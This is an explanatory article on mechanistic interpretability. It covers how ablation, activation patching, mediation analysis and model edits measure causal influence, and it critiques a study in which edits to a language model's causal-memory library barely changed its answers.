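# When internal structure does not reach the output: bypassed components and what edits and ablations show about causal influence

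## What does it mean to read, edit or use a component of a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. A network is a large arithmetic function whose constants, called weights, are learned from data. People design the training procedure, but nobody designs the intermediate steps of the resulting computation. Researchers examine the network for parts with an identifiable role, called components. A component can be a layer, a single unit, a direction in the space of internal values, or a memory slot that an engineer built in.

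Researchers read and edit model components partly to control the model's behavior. If a component holds an outdated fact, or a concept that should play no role in a decision, changing the component looks like the natural repair. Xun (2026), in *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, uses the term "circuit-board intuition" for the assumption that if someone can expose and modify a structure inside a model, the modification should appear in the output. Methods that find where a fact sits in the weights and overwrite it there depend on this intuition, as do analyses that decode internal structure and treat it as the computation itself. Xun tested the intuition on a language model that contains an editable library of causal mechanisms. Understanding how it could fail requires knowing how information travels through a language model and what the common experiments measure.

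### The residual stream and the readout

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector called its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the vector at each position separately. Both compute updates that are added to the existing vectors rather than replacing them.

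The residual stream is the running vector at each position, to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers take their input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as a sum. If h₀ is the embedding, and aₖ and bₖ are the updates from the attention heads and the MLP of layer k, the stream after L layers is

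h_L = h₀ + (a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂) + … + (a_L + b_L)

The readout is the last stage of the model, which turns this internal state into an answer. In a standard language model, it rescales the final vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the logits determine how likely each token is to come next. Some models also have a separate answer head, a small module that produces a number or a label.

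A transformer always has a path around any single component, because the residual stream is a sum and removing one term leaves the others in place. At each attention block and each MLP, a signal can either pass through the block and become part of its update or continue along the stream. A model with 12 layers has 24 such blocks, which gives 2²⁴ routes from embedding to readout, about 16.8 million, and half of them miss any given block. The shortest route, which Elhage and colleagues call the direct path, goes through no layers. Alone, it can only reflect which token tends to follow the present one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack", so a path around a component may carry nothing useful. The routes that matter more run through the other heads of the same layer, which work in parallel, and through the layers before and after.

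In a plain stack of layers without these additive connections, each layer's output is the only input to the next, so an experimenter who overwrites one layer's full output controls everything downstream. To get the same control in a transformer, the experimenter would have to overwrite the entire residual stream at some depth, at every token position.

A later layer does not necessarily use what an earlier layer adds to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore use parts of the stream that do not overlap, in which case they do not interact. Elhage and colleagues describe this with "virtual weights", the product of the matrix through which an earlier layer adds its result and the matrix through which a later layer takes its input. If the product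 is close to zero, the later layer receives almost nothing of what the earlier one added. Information also stays in the stream until some layer deletes it by adding its negative, so it can remain intact and readable up to the readout without affecting anything.

The sum shows which routes exist, but experiments are needed to measure how much of an edit persists along them. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* considers an edit that adds a vector v to the stream at one layer. A later state will not equal the old state plus v, or plus some simple function of v, because the MLPs and normalisation steps in between respond non-linearly to their changed input, and attention brings in information from other positions.

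### Four operations and four questions

A railway station can stand in for the model. The control office sends a timetable to both the departures board in the hall and a paper sheet in the driver's cab. The timetable is the input, the board is the component, and the train's departure time is the answer.

To probe a model, a researcher records its internal values on many inputs and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict some property from them, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence or the truth of a statement. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the property is decodable. The logit lens is a related method that needs no training, because it applies the model's own unembedding matrix to an intermediate state. Decodability doesn't show that the model uses the information, just as passengers' ability to tell from a departure board when a train will leave is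 no evidence that the driver looks at the board. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the availability of information, which a probe measures, from its causal use. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes the concern that a complex classifier may infer features that the network itself does not use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility of a common cause, in which something in an earlier layer affects both the decoded values and the behaviour, as a timetable determines both what the board shows and when the train leaves.

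Ablation tests whether a model needs a component. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on another input, and then checks how the model's output changes. If it doesn't change, the model could do without the component on that input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for an internal value, but they generally recommend values from another prompt over both. Zeros and averages tend to push a model further from its normal internal states, and they remove information indiscriminately. For example, internal values on the prompt "The Colosseum is in" encode the prompt's language, the landmark's identity and the fact that the sentence is about a location, and a zero removes whichever of these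 the component held.

Activation patching, or a transplant, tests whether a component can change the model's answer. In the example Heimersheim and Nanda use, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the component's value. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces the component's own value with the saved one, and checks whether the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift has to do with the landmark and not with English or grammar.

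What a transplant tests also depends on its direction. Putting a value from an intact prompt into a run on an altered one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the original answer. Putting a value from the altered prompt into the intact run tests whether the original value is necessary, which is the same as ablation with a value from another input. Neither property implies the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this for an idealised model in which transplanting any one of several components is enough to flip the answer, but removing any one of them does not flip it.

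Editing tests whether a chosen change has the intended result. An edit operator is a defined change to a component's content, such as flipping the sign of a stored causal link so that "A raises B" becomes "A lowers B". An experimenter can transplant a value from another run of the same model without knowing what it means, but an edit starts from an interpretation of the content and predicts a particular new answer. It therefore tests the interpretation and the component's influence together. Suppose someone changes 9:15 to 9:40 on the board. If the train then waits until 9:40, the result supports both. If it leaves at 9:52, the result suggests that the board has influence but the person editing it misunderstood it. If it still leaves at 9:15, the edit did not affect the departure, even if the new entry on the board looks correct.

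### Total, direct and indirect effect

Researchers use causal mediation analysis to measure how much of the input's effect on a model's answer passes through a component. This statistical method splits the effect of a cause into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models. The answer can be written as y = f(m(x), x), where x is the input, m(x) is the component's value on that input, and the second x stands for every route that does not pass through the component. Changing the input from x to x′ can therefore change the answer through the component, through the other routes, or through both.

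Total effect = f(m(x′), x′) − f(m(x), x)

Direct effect = f(m(x), x′) − f(m(x), x)

Indirect effect = f(m(x′), x) − f(m(x), x)

The total effect is the whole change in the answer. For the direct effect the experimenter changes the input but holds the component at its old value, so that only the routes around it can respond. For the indirect effect the input stays as it was and the component alone takes the value it would have had on the new input. (Vig and colleagues use proportional changes in place of plain differences, with the same logic.)

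Suppose the control office moves the train from 9:15 to 9:40. The three effects, in minutes, depend on the rule the driver follows:

| The driver leaves at | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| the time on the sheet | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| the time on the board | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| the later of the two times | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| the earlier of the two times | 25 | 0 | 0 |

When a driver combines the sheet and the board, their separate effects add up to 50 minutes under the "later" rule and to zero under the "earlier" rule, although the true delay is 25 minutes in both cases. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) explains that, with these definitions, the effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear models, and neural networks are not linear. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) uses formulas that always add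 up, because it measures the direct effect with the component already at its new value, as f(m(x′), x′) − f(m(x′), x). Under the "later" rule, however, these formulas assign all 25 minutes to the board and none to the sheet, although the sheet alone would have delayed the train just as long.

Ablations and edits change the component and leave the input alone, and in these experiments the terms total, direct and indirect effect have related but different meanings. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect as the whole change in the answer when the component is set to a new value m′, which is f(m′, x) − f(m(x), x). If m′ is m(x′), this equals what mediation analysis calls the indirect effect. The paper divides the total effect into a direct effect, which goes straight from the component to the readout with all other components held at their original values,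 and an indirect effect, which passes through later components as they respond. In mediation analysis, the direct effect is instead the part of an input change's effect that bypasses the component. Under the paper's definition, a component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next-token prediction, because only attention heads carry information across positions.

### Bypass, missing connection, backup

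A bypass is a path from input to answer that does not pass through the component and carries the answer without it. Every transformer has paths around its components, but they are bypasses only if they carry the answer. In terms of the formulas for a changed input, the indirect effect is zero and the direct effect equals the total, for all the inputs under test. Both conditions are necessary. Under the "earlier" rule the indirect effect is also zero, but the direct effect does not equal the total, because the driver still depends on the board: had it stayed at 9:15, the train would have left at 9:15 despite the new sheet. Only a driver who ignores the board and follows the sheet has a bypass around the board. An experimenter who changes only the board will then find a total effect of zero, whatever time it shows, while every new timetable still changes when the train leaves.

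Removing a component can leave a model's output unchanged for at least three reasons. The component may be bypassed, meaning that the architecture connects it to the readout but the model relies on another route even when the component is intact. It may have no connection to the readout at all, in which case no amount of training could give it influence. Or it may have a backup, meaning that the model normally uses it but another component takes over when it is removed.

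The circuit-board intuition therefore holds only if the component is connected to later computation, the trained weights make that computation depend on the component's content, and no later layer cancels a change to that content before it reaches the readout. An engineer can guarantee the connection by design, but the other two conditions depend on training. Decoding the component does not test them, which is why Joshi and colleagues object when researchers use decodability to justify claims of control. Interventions come closer to testing them but also have limits. According to Barez and colleagues, even when experiments have confirmed a mechanism's causal role, the mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, and an intervention that steers one model on a task may not transfer to another model or setting.

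## What happened when a language model was trained with an editable causal library?

Xun attached a library of memory slots to a small transformer. Each slot holds an explicit description of a causal mechanism, including which variable affects which and whether the effect is positive or negative. Xun rewrote these descriptions after training. Every rewrite successfully changed the library, but the model's answers changed by no more than 0.0002. Xun concludes that the library helps to route evidence through the model but plays no part in producing the answer, and that training caused this separation. The measurements are good evidence that the edits had almost no effect, but the explanation is much less certain because Xun reports no test showing that the descriptions could ever have influenced the answer.

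### Synthetic worlds with exact answers

In ordinary text, the kind of evidence a question requires tends to vary with its topic, wording and frequency, so it is hard to tell which of these a language model responds to. Xun avoided this problem by generating artificial worlds. Each world is a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each that computes its value from its causes and random noise. An intervention overrides one variable's equation and sets that variable to a chosen value, as a clinical trial does when it assigns doses that doctors would otherwise choose. Because Xun had the equations, he could calculate the exact result of any intervention and compare the language model's answer with it.

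*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) describes a generator of such worlds in more detail. It draws between 5 and 12 variables, links them at random, mixes linear and non-linear equations, and can add a hidden common cause. In the worlds reserved for testing, the observed association between two variables has the opposite sign from the causal effect, a form of Simpson's paradox, so a model that merely copies the association gets the direction wrong. Suppose sicker patients receive higher doses of a drug and also recover less often. High doses are then associated with poor recovery even if the drug helps. In one sampled world, the correlation between X and Y was −0.86, although forcing X up by one unit raised Y by about 0.53.

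In that companion study, the prompt contains a few records from one world, followed by a question such as what Y would be if someone set X to 0.5. The library experiment also gives each query a known evidence type, the kind of information the answer requires. The smaller version of the model has three types and the larger one has six, including identity, relation, sign and confidence.

### The library and its edit operators

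The smaller model has 22.6 million parameters and 200 slots, and the larger one has about 125 million parameters and 600 slots. In the larger model, an ordinary transformer (the backbone) has 116.66 million parameters, and the library and several small added modules have the other 9.55 million. Xun divided the slots among the evidence types in advance. Each slot contains a list of edges (causal links from one variable to another), sign bits that mark an effect as positive or negative, and some numerical parameters.

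One of the added modules, the gating head, routes pieces of evidence to slots. Another, the answer head, is the readout and returns a number, ŷ. Xun trained the larger model for 40,000 steps on freshly generated worlds. The training objective rewarded it for predicting the next token, answering correctly and spreading its use of the slots.

To find out what makes the slots specialise, Xun trained three versions that differ only in how the gating head learns. In the supervised version, an extra term in the objective rewards the gating head for sorting evidence by type. The "emergent" version has no such term, so its routing is unconstrained. The "blocks" version also lacks type labels, but its architecture favours routing evidence in blocks. Xun also trained a plain transformer of about the same size, without the library, to check whether the library makes the model worse at predicting text.

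Four edit operators change the structure of a stored mechanism by flipping the sign of a link, adding an edge, removing one, or swapping one for another. A fifth adjusts numerical parameters by training selected rows of the library for at most 50 more steps. The editing tool saves a copy of the library before each edit so a user can undo it.

### Did the slots organise by evidence type?

Xun measured the organisation with mutual information, which expresses how much the choice of slot reveals about a query's evidence type. For slots s and types t, it is

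I(S;T) = Σ p(s,t) · ln [ p(s,t) / (p(s) · p(t)) ]

Here p(s,t) is the share of all queries that have type t and go to slot s, p(s) is the share that go to slot s, and p(t) is the share that have type t. Mutual information is measured in nats. With two slots and 50 queries of each of two types, the mutual information is zero if each slot receives half of the queries of each type. It is about 0.12 nats if each slot receives 37 queries of one type and 13 of the other, and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if each slot receives all the queries of one type and none of the other.

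The raw score overstates the organisation, because some mutual information arises by chance. A slot that handles only one query always looks perfectly matched to that query's type, and 320 queries spread over 600 slots can leave many such slots. Xun therefore shuffled the type labels 2,000 times and recalculated the score each time. The "excess" is the real score minus the average shuffled score, and z is the excess divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. Xun set a pass mark of 3 for z.

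| Test | Version | z for each trained model | Excess in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.6M | Supervised | 4.47, 5.99, 7.02 | 0.072 to 0.124 |
| 22.6M | Emergent | 0.21 | near zero |
| 22.6M | Blocks | 0.14 | near zero |
| 125M, 320 queries | Supervised | 6.09, 7.75, 5.62 | 0.141, 0.164, 0.134 |
| 125M, 320 queries | Emergent | 1.09 | 0.019 |
| 125M, 320 queries | Blocks | 2.38 | 0.050 |
| 125M, 1,280 queries | Supervised | 15.15, 13.20, 13.77 | 0.128, 0.103, 0.120 |
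| 125M, 1,280 queries | Emergent | 7.58 | 0.047 |
| 125M, 1,280 queries | Blocks | 10.88, 12.05 | 0.057, 0.081 |

All three smaller supervised models passed, and the smaller unsupervised ones showed no organisation beyond chance. The average excess of 0.0998 nats fell just short of the 0.10 that Xun had set for a "strong" result, so he graded the result as moderate. In another control, Xun replaced the type labels with arbitrary ones, and the gating head failed to learn them. Supervision therefore appears to work only when the labels correspond to real differences in the evidence.

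Xun had required the unsupervised models to score within two standard deviations of zero, to show that the test does not find organisation where there is none. At 125M, the blocks model scored 2.38, so Xun suspended the claim to look for a fault. An untrained model scored −0.23 and five runs with shuffled labels scored between −1.72 and 1.36, so the test itself seemed sound. A second blocks model then scored 3.89. The larger model evidently develops some organisation without any type labels.

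This meant that a score above zero no longer showed an effect of supervision, so Xun instead tested the difference between supervised and unsupervised models. He shuffled the labels in the same way for both models in a pair and checked whether their real difference stood out from the shuffled differences. Five of six pairs reached the pass mark of 3, but the sixth reached only 2.68, and Xun's preset rule required all six to pass. He then trained three new supervised models and two new unsupervised ones and tested them on 1,280 queries. All six pairs passed, with values from 5.02 to 7.87.

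The z values were much higher in this replication because four times as many queries make the shuffled scores vary less. The excess itself was somewhat lower than before, so the higher z values do not indicate stronger organisation. In the formal comparison, the unsupervised models' excess was between 37 and 56 per cent of the supervised models'. Xun also disclosed a third blocks model, outside the formal comparison, with an excess of 0.081 nats. Against that model, one of the three supervised models reached only 2.21.

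Xun states in his abstract that the organisation does not emerge in unsupervised models, but his figures support this only at 22.6M parameters. At 125M, the alignment partly develops without supervision, and supervision strengthens it. Xun changed the model size and the number of types together, so he cannot say which is responsible for the difference.

### Edits that changed the library but not the answer

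For the boundary measurement, an experimenter makes an edit and records the change in both the component and the answer. Xun flipped signs in the library in 150 cases. The stored sign changed as intended every time, but the answer moved by at most 2×10⁻⁴.

Xun does not state the typical size of ŷ, but the companion study allows a rough comparison. In its test worlds, X raises Y by about 0.57 per unit on average, so reversing that effect would change the correct answer at X = 1 by about 1.1. If answers in the library experiment are on a similar scale, the largest observed change was less than 1/5,000 of what a working sign flip should produce.

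Xun also gives a much smaller figure, 3.4×10⁻⁶, from a preregistered test that used 150 queries on each of three 125M models. Before collecting the data, Xun set the pass mark at a change of no more than 10⁻³. He does not explain why the two figures differ. The larger one probably comes from earlier work on the 22.6M model, since Xun reports it next to results from that size, and his archive lists the editing tests that established the boundary before those on the 125M models. If so, the effect of an edit was about 60 times smaller in the larger model, and Xun's claim that the boundary is stable across sizes would mean that both values are far below the pass mark, not that they are similar.

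Both figures seem to come from sign flips alone, although Xun sometimes refers to "structural edits" in general. His tests of the undo function include the other structural operators, but he gives no separate figures for how adding, removing or swapping an edge affects the answer.

Xun also stresses that the edits caused exactly zero collateral change. Low collateral change is valuable when an edit works, because correcting one fact often disturbs others. It means little when an edit has no effect, because such an edit can't disturb other facts either.

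### Parameter edits, undoing edits and the cost of the library

The fifth operator had more influence than the sign flips. Following the style of ROME, a method for overwriting single facts in a model's weights, Xun trained selected library rows towards a new result. The edit scored 0.855 at the trained point but 0.124 on held-out variants of the same query. Xun does not define the score precisely, but it appears to be the share of the intended change that the edit achieved. The three 125M models scored 0.884, 0.935 and 0.917 at the trained point but averaged 0.217 on held-out variants, below the pass mark of 0.30.

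A change that works at one point but mostly fails on its variants looks more like a memorised answer than a corrected mechanism. If the model had learned a new rule about how X affects Y, its answers to other questions about X and Y should have changed too. Xun therefore does not claim that editing the library can control the model's behaviour.

The undo function worked in every test. For each of three models, the tool restored the exact original bits after 250 single edits and after 1,000 undo steps from stacks of 20 edits. The backbone stayed unchanged in 1,250 comparisons, and failed edits left the library unchanged. Xun acknowledges that most of this follows from the design, since the tool saves everything it may need to restore. One check compared the model's function before an edit and after its reversal, allowing a deviation of up to 10⁻⁶. This check adds little here, because when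 an edit changes the answer by a few millionths at most, the answer would be almost the same even if the tool had failed to undo the edit.

Adding the library barely affected language modelling. The losses of the three supervised models differed from the plain transformer's by 0.0058, 0.0082 and 0.0071 nats, within the permitted 0.02. The largest gap corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 per cent in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Both kinds of model also passed all 50 items in a test based on Simpson's paradox.

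Xun presents this result as evidence that adding the library doesn't hurt performance. It also suggests that a model doesn't need the library for these tasks, because a plain transformer does them equally well. Models that have the library may still use it to solve the same problems by a different method. Xun could have checked by removing the library from a trained model, or replacing it with the library state from another world, and testing the answers again, but he reports no such test.

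### Did training disconnect the library?

Xun argues that the result is not a trivial consequence of the architecture, because the library is the model's "only writable causal state" and the backbone receives representations that have passed through it. On his account, the stored mechanisms could have affected the answer, but training left the answer independent of them.

However, "only writable" describes what the editing tool can change. The model may hold the same causal information elsewhere in the backbone, which has over 116 million trained parameters, or the prompt may supply the evidence directly. The claim about representations is also incomplete, because Xun gives no equation for how a slot's contents enter the backbone. A slot holds numerical parameters as well as edge lists and sign bits, so a representation could pass through a slot and incorporate its trained numbers but not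 its sign bits. If the program never converts the sign bits into numbers that the backbone receives, the connection was missing from the start, so training did not cause the separation.

The parameter edits provide some evidence that at least part of the library is connected to the readout. If their score measures the answer, as the comparison with held-out variants implies, then training a few library rows moved the answer most of the way to a chosen target, which would be impossible if no part of the library had a path to the readout. The edits provide little evidence about the sign bits, because a different operator changes those bits and they may enter the computation differently or not at all.

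Xun's change of 3.4×10⁻⁶ may not be a sign of a working connection, because rounding alone could plausibly produce it if the computer added the same terms in a different order before and after the edit. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The size of the error depends on the number format, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates with one value stored in three formats. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 1.2×10⁻⁷ apart, so Xun's change amounts to fewer than 30 of these gaps.

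On the other hand, a computer normally keeps the same order of operations across identical runs. Repeated runs on a single device typically give identical results, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* likewise describes all the routines in a language model's forward pass as deterministic. If Xun ran the model under identical conditions before and after the edit, even a tiny difference would be a real effect of the edit. Running the model twice without an edit would show whether its results vary on their own, but Xun doesn't report doing this.

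Xun discusses his figure of exactly zero collateral change under locality "at the state level", so it more likely means that the other slots stayed the same, which the editing tool guarantees by design. The figure would help if it referred instead to the answers to other queries, because it would then show that those answers repeat exactly.

*Evidence-Type Competition* contains an instructive contrast, in a related model without the library. Xun ran that model on a prompt with misleading observational records and again with the numbers in those records set to zero. He then transplanted internal values from the second run into the first, at the token positions of the records. Success was measured as

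R = (patched slope − original slope) / (slope with zeroed records − original slope)

where the slope is the predicted effect of X on Y. A value of 1 means that the transplant fully reproduced the effect of zeroing the records, and 0 means that it did nothing. In the first four of the model's eight layers, R was between 1.01 and 1.04. In the next three it was between 0.81 and 0.92, and in the last layer it was exactly 0.000.

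The exact zero probably follows from the architecture, because no attention head remains after the last layer to carry information from the records to the position where the model produces its answer. A missing connection gives an exact zero as long as rounding is the same in both runs, whereas a connection that the model barely uses would usually give a small non-zero value. It therefore matters whether Xun's 3.4×10⁻⁶ is rounding error or a real effect, but the data he reports are not enough to tell.

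The high values in the earlier layers point to a possible bypass. In the companion model, information in the prompt reaches the answer through the residual stream at the positions of the evidence, without a library. Erasing the observational records from the prompt of a trained model also changed its predicted effect from −0.09 to +0.56 times the true effect. The backbone of the library model may likewise read the evidence from the prompt and calculate the answer without using the stored mechanisms. Xun did not run the corresponding transplant on the library model, so this remains a conjecture.

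### Which controls would test the claim?

Supporting Xun's claim that training decoupled the library requires a measurement from before the decoupling. He could have flipped the same signs in an untrained model and then again at intervals during training. If sensitivity to the flips started well above rounding error and fell towards zero, that would support his account. If it was zero from the beginning, the sign bits probably had no connection to the readout. Xun did include an untrained model, but only to check the mutual-information test.

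A positive control, a case where an effect is known to exist, would also address this doubt by showing that the test could have detected an effect. Xun could have trained a readout to use the sign bits and then repeated the edits. If the answers changed, the architecture would clearly be able to carry a sign flip to the output. Xun suggests training readouts this way in future research, but neither his main text nor his appendices report a readout trained to use the codes, or a test of edits on an untrained model.

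Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, provides an example of what such a case can look like. Niu trained small transformers on artificial facts and on questions that combine two of them, such as asking for the employer of someone's sister. Some of the models had a shared memory, whose connection to the rest Niu specifies. In the models that run the same layers repeatedly, the update is

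x⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ʳ⁾ + Mem(LN(h⁽ʳ⁾))

Here h⁽ʳ⁾ is the residual stream after round r, LN is a normalisation step, and Mem is the memory's output, which the model adds to the stream. Niu also tested a standard 12-layer transformer that reads from the memory after layers 3, 6 and 9.

For each edit, Niu changed one fact and increased the edit's strength until the model gave the new answer to the direct question. Niu then checked whether the answers to two-step questions changed to match, counting only edits that had produced the new direct answer. The two-step answers changed to match in 71 to 96 per cent of cases in the 12-layer model with memory, depending on the training run, and in at most 3 per cent without memory. Edits to built-in memory can therefore affect the model's answers, and an experiment can detect this effect. But Niu's memory holds trained numerical values, so the comparison can't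 replace a test of Xun's sign bits.

The missing controls limit what the result can show about the circuit-board intuition. A strict version of that intuition, that changing any exposed structure in a model changes its output, is false if Xun's sign flips had no effect for whatever reason. But few people would expect an edit to matter if nothing connects the edited part to the answer. The more interesting claim is that training can route the answer around a component that was connected and available. Xun speculates that this might happen because discrete codes work better as addresses than as inputs to a calculation. The experiment is equally compatible with such rerouting and with sign bits that never had a path to the answer.

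### Does the library scaffold routing?

Xun describes the stored codes as something that "scaffolds" routing, and calls the library a "typed routing index". He supports this mostly with mutual information, which measures association. It shows that evidence of a certain type tends to go to certain slots, but not that the codes in those slots influence where the evidence goes.

The supervised and unsupervised models had the same architecture and training recipe apart from the gating, so supervision very probably caused the stronger organisation in the supervised models. This is unsurprising, because the supervised gating head is rewarded for sorting evidence by type. The comparison does not show whether the contents of the slots help with the sorting. The gating head might rely entirely on its own weights and the incoming evidence, in which case it would route everything the same way if the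 slots' edge lists and signs were blank.

Xun could test whether the codes affect routing by editing them and recording whether the gating head chooses different slots. He could test whether routing affects the answer by forcing the evidence into the wrong slots and measuring how the answer changes. He reports neither test, so "the slots correlate with evidence type" would describe the present findings more accurately than "the codes scaffold routing".

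Ternovtsii (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, carried out tests of this kind on other models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small modules, called experts. Steering the routing towards an expert associated with time raised the probability of time-related words by a median of 321 per cent across 44 prompts. Suppressing an expert associated with geography lowered the probability of geographical words by 23 per cent. Ternovtsii changed the routing and observed a change in the output, so the results support a causal role for those experts in a way that mutual information between experts and topics could not.

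### Limits of the experiment

Xun, the sole author, used only data from synthetic worlds and tested two model sizes from one family of architectures. He trained three supervised models at the smaller size and six at the larger, with fewer unsupervised models and only one plain transformer for comparison. The results may therefore not carry over to models trained on natural text, whose internal structure develops without an engineer specifying it. Xun considers it an open question whether the same boundary exists in those models.

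One planned test would check whether edits to the library persist when training continues. Xun set the criteria and, on 6 August 2026, approved the test to go ahead, but the August version of the paper lists it as pending and contains no data from it.

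## Why would training send the answer around an editable component?

Xun's sign bits may never have had a path to the answer. But ordinary training can also leave a component that does have a path with almost no influence, even when the component's content is correct. A model with only two weights shows how.

### Two signals that carry the same label

Suppose a model must output a label y, which is either +1 or −1, and two signals reach its readout. The editable component supplies m, which always equals y. Another route supplies r, which always equals 10y. Each signal alone reveals the label perfectly. The readout multiplies them by two trained weights, a and b, and adds the results:

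score = a·m + b·r

Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is ½(score − y)² and η is the step size, the two moves are

change in a = η · (y − score) · m

change in b = η · (y − score) · r

These formulas differ only in their last factor, and r is always ten times m, so each step moves b ten times as far as a. Both weights started at zero, so b is ten times a after every step. With y = 1 and η = 0.005, the score is 0.505 after one step, 0.755 after two and 0.879 after three.

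The weights stop changing when the score equals y, which requires a + 10b = 1. Substituting b = 10a gives 101a = 1, so a = 1/101 and b = 10/101. The component therefore supplies 1/101 of the score and the other route supplies 100/101. The other route supplies 100 times as much because r is ten times larger and training also gives it a weight ten times larger.

If an experimenter now flips m from 1 to −1, the score becomes 100/101 − 1/101 = 99/101, or about 0.98. Flipping r instead gives about −0.98. A probe would recover the label from m without a single error, yet m is almost irrelevant to the answer. Its influence shrinks quickly as the difference in size grows:

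| Size of r relative to m | Share of the score from m | Score after flipping m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1/101 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1/10,001 | 0.9998 |

The model doesn't need to favor r to fit the labels. With a = 1 and b = 0, it would fit every example just as well, and flipping m would reverse the answer. Any pair of weights with a + 10b = 1 fits perfectly, and gradient descent from zero reaches the pair closest to zero. Once the error is zero, both moves are zero, so nothing shifts weight from r to m. Other measures of error that depend only on the score and the label give the same 1:10 ratio, because they change both moves by the same factor.

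In a deeper network, a signal passes through several trained weights in a row, which can widen the gap. Suppose each signal passes through two weights, all four weights start at 0.01, and the training steps are very small. Each weight then grows in proportion to its current size, and the weights on r's route grow at ten times the rate of those on m's. By the time the score reaches 1, r's weights have grown to about 0.32, but m's have reached only 0.014. The component supplies about 0.0002 of the score, so flipping it leaves a score of 0.9996.

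### Concept bottlenecks and the residual channel

The same competition can occur in concept bottleneck models, which researchers designed so that people can inspect and correct a network's intermediate steps. Such a model first predicts a list of named concepts from its input and then calculates the answer from those concepts. With x as the input, ĉ as the predicted concepts and ŷ as the answer,

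ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include the colour of its breast, and the answer would be the species. If the model mistakes a brown breast for a grey one, a person can correct that concept and run f again without retraining. In the pure form of this design, f receives only the concepts, so there is no bypass around them as a group.

The concepts may not contain enough information to determine the answer. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of clothing pictures in which the concept "tops" fits T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. In one of the paper's datasets, a classifier given the true values of all eight concepts identified the item in 60 per cent of cases, while an ordinary network working from the picture reached 92.7 per cent. A longer list of concepts would help, but people would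 have to choose the extra concepts and label the training examples for them.

Designers therefore often add a residual channel, or side channel, which carries further information from the input to the readout:

ŷ = f(ĉ, r(x))

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much a residual channel can help. They took a dataset of 50 kinds of animal and reduced its 85 concepts to nine. A model that answered from nine yes-or-no concepts reached 68.4 per cent accuracy. Their model with a residual channel reached 91.8 per cent, close to the 92.5 per cent of an ordinary network.

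But the residual channel has access to the whole input, and no one labels its contents. It can encode information that the concepts lack, but it can also encode the concepts a second time. The readout then receives two signals for the same fact, as in the worked example, and correcting a concept leaves its duplicate in the residual unchanged.

Even without a separate channel, a component can carry information that its label does not describe and that a person cannot control. Many bottleneck models pass on each concept as a probability, and during training the model can learn to encode unrelated facts in small differences in that number, a problem called concept leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues found it in a standard bottleneck model that reached 91.2 per cent accuracy on the clothing data, although the true concepts support only 60. As they corrected more concepts, accuracy fell to about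 60 per cent, because each correction also erased the extra information.

### Tests that randomise the concepts or the residual

If correcting a concept improves the answers, the concept has some influence, but the answer may still come mainly from the residual. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, therefore ran two further tests. In one, they replaced an image's predicted concepts with those predicted for another image chosen at random. In the other, they randomised the residual.

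One dataset, CIFAR-100, has 100 object classes in 20 groups of five. The groups served as concepts, so without a residual, even a model that predicted every concept correctly would reach only 20 per cent accuracy. A second dataset contains photographs of 200 bird species, with a set of concepts that determines the species. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Dataset and model | No change | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
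|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no residual | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | – |
| CIFAR-100, plain residual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100, mutual-information penalty | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Birds, no residual | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| Birds, plain residual | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Birds, linear decorrelation | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Birds, mutual-information penalty | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

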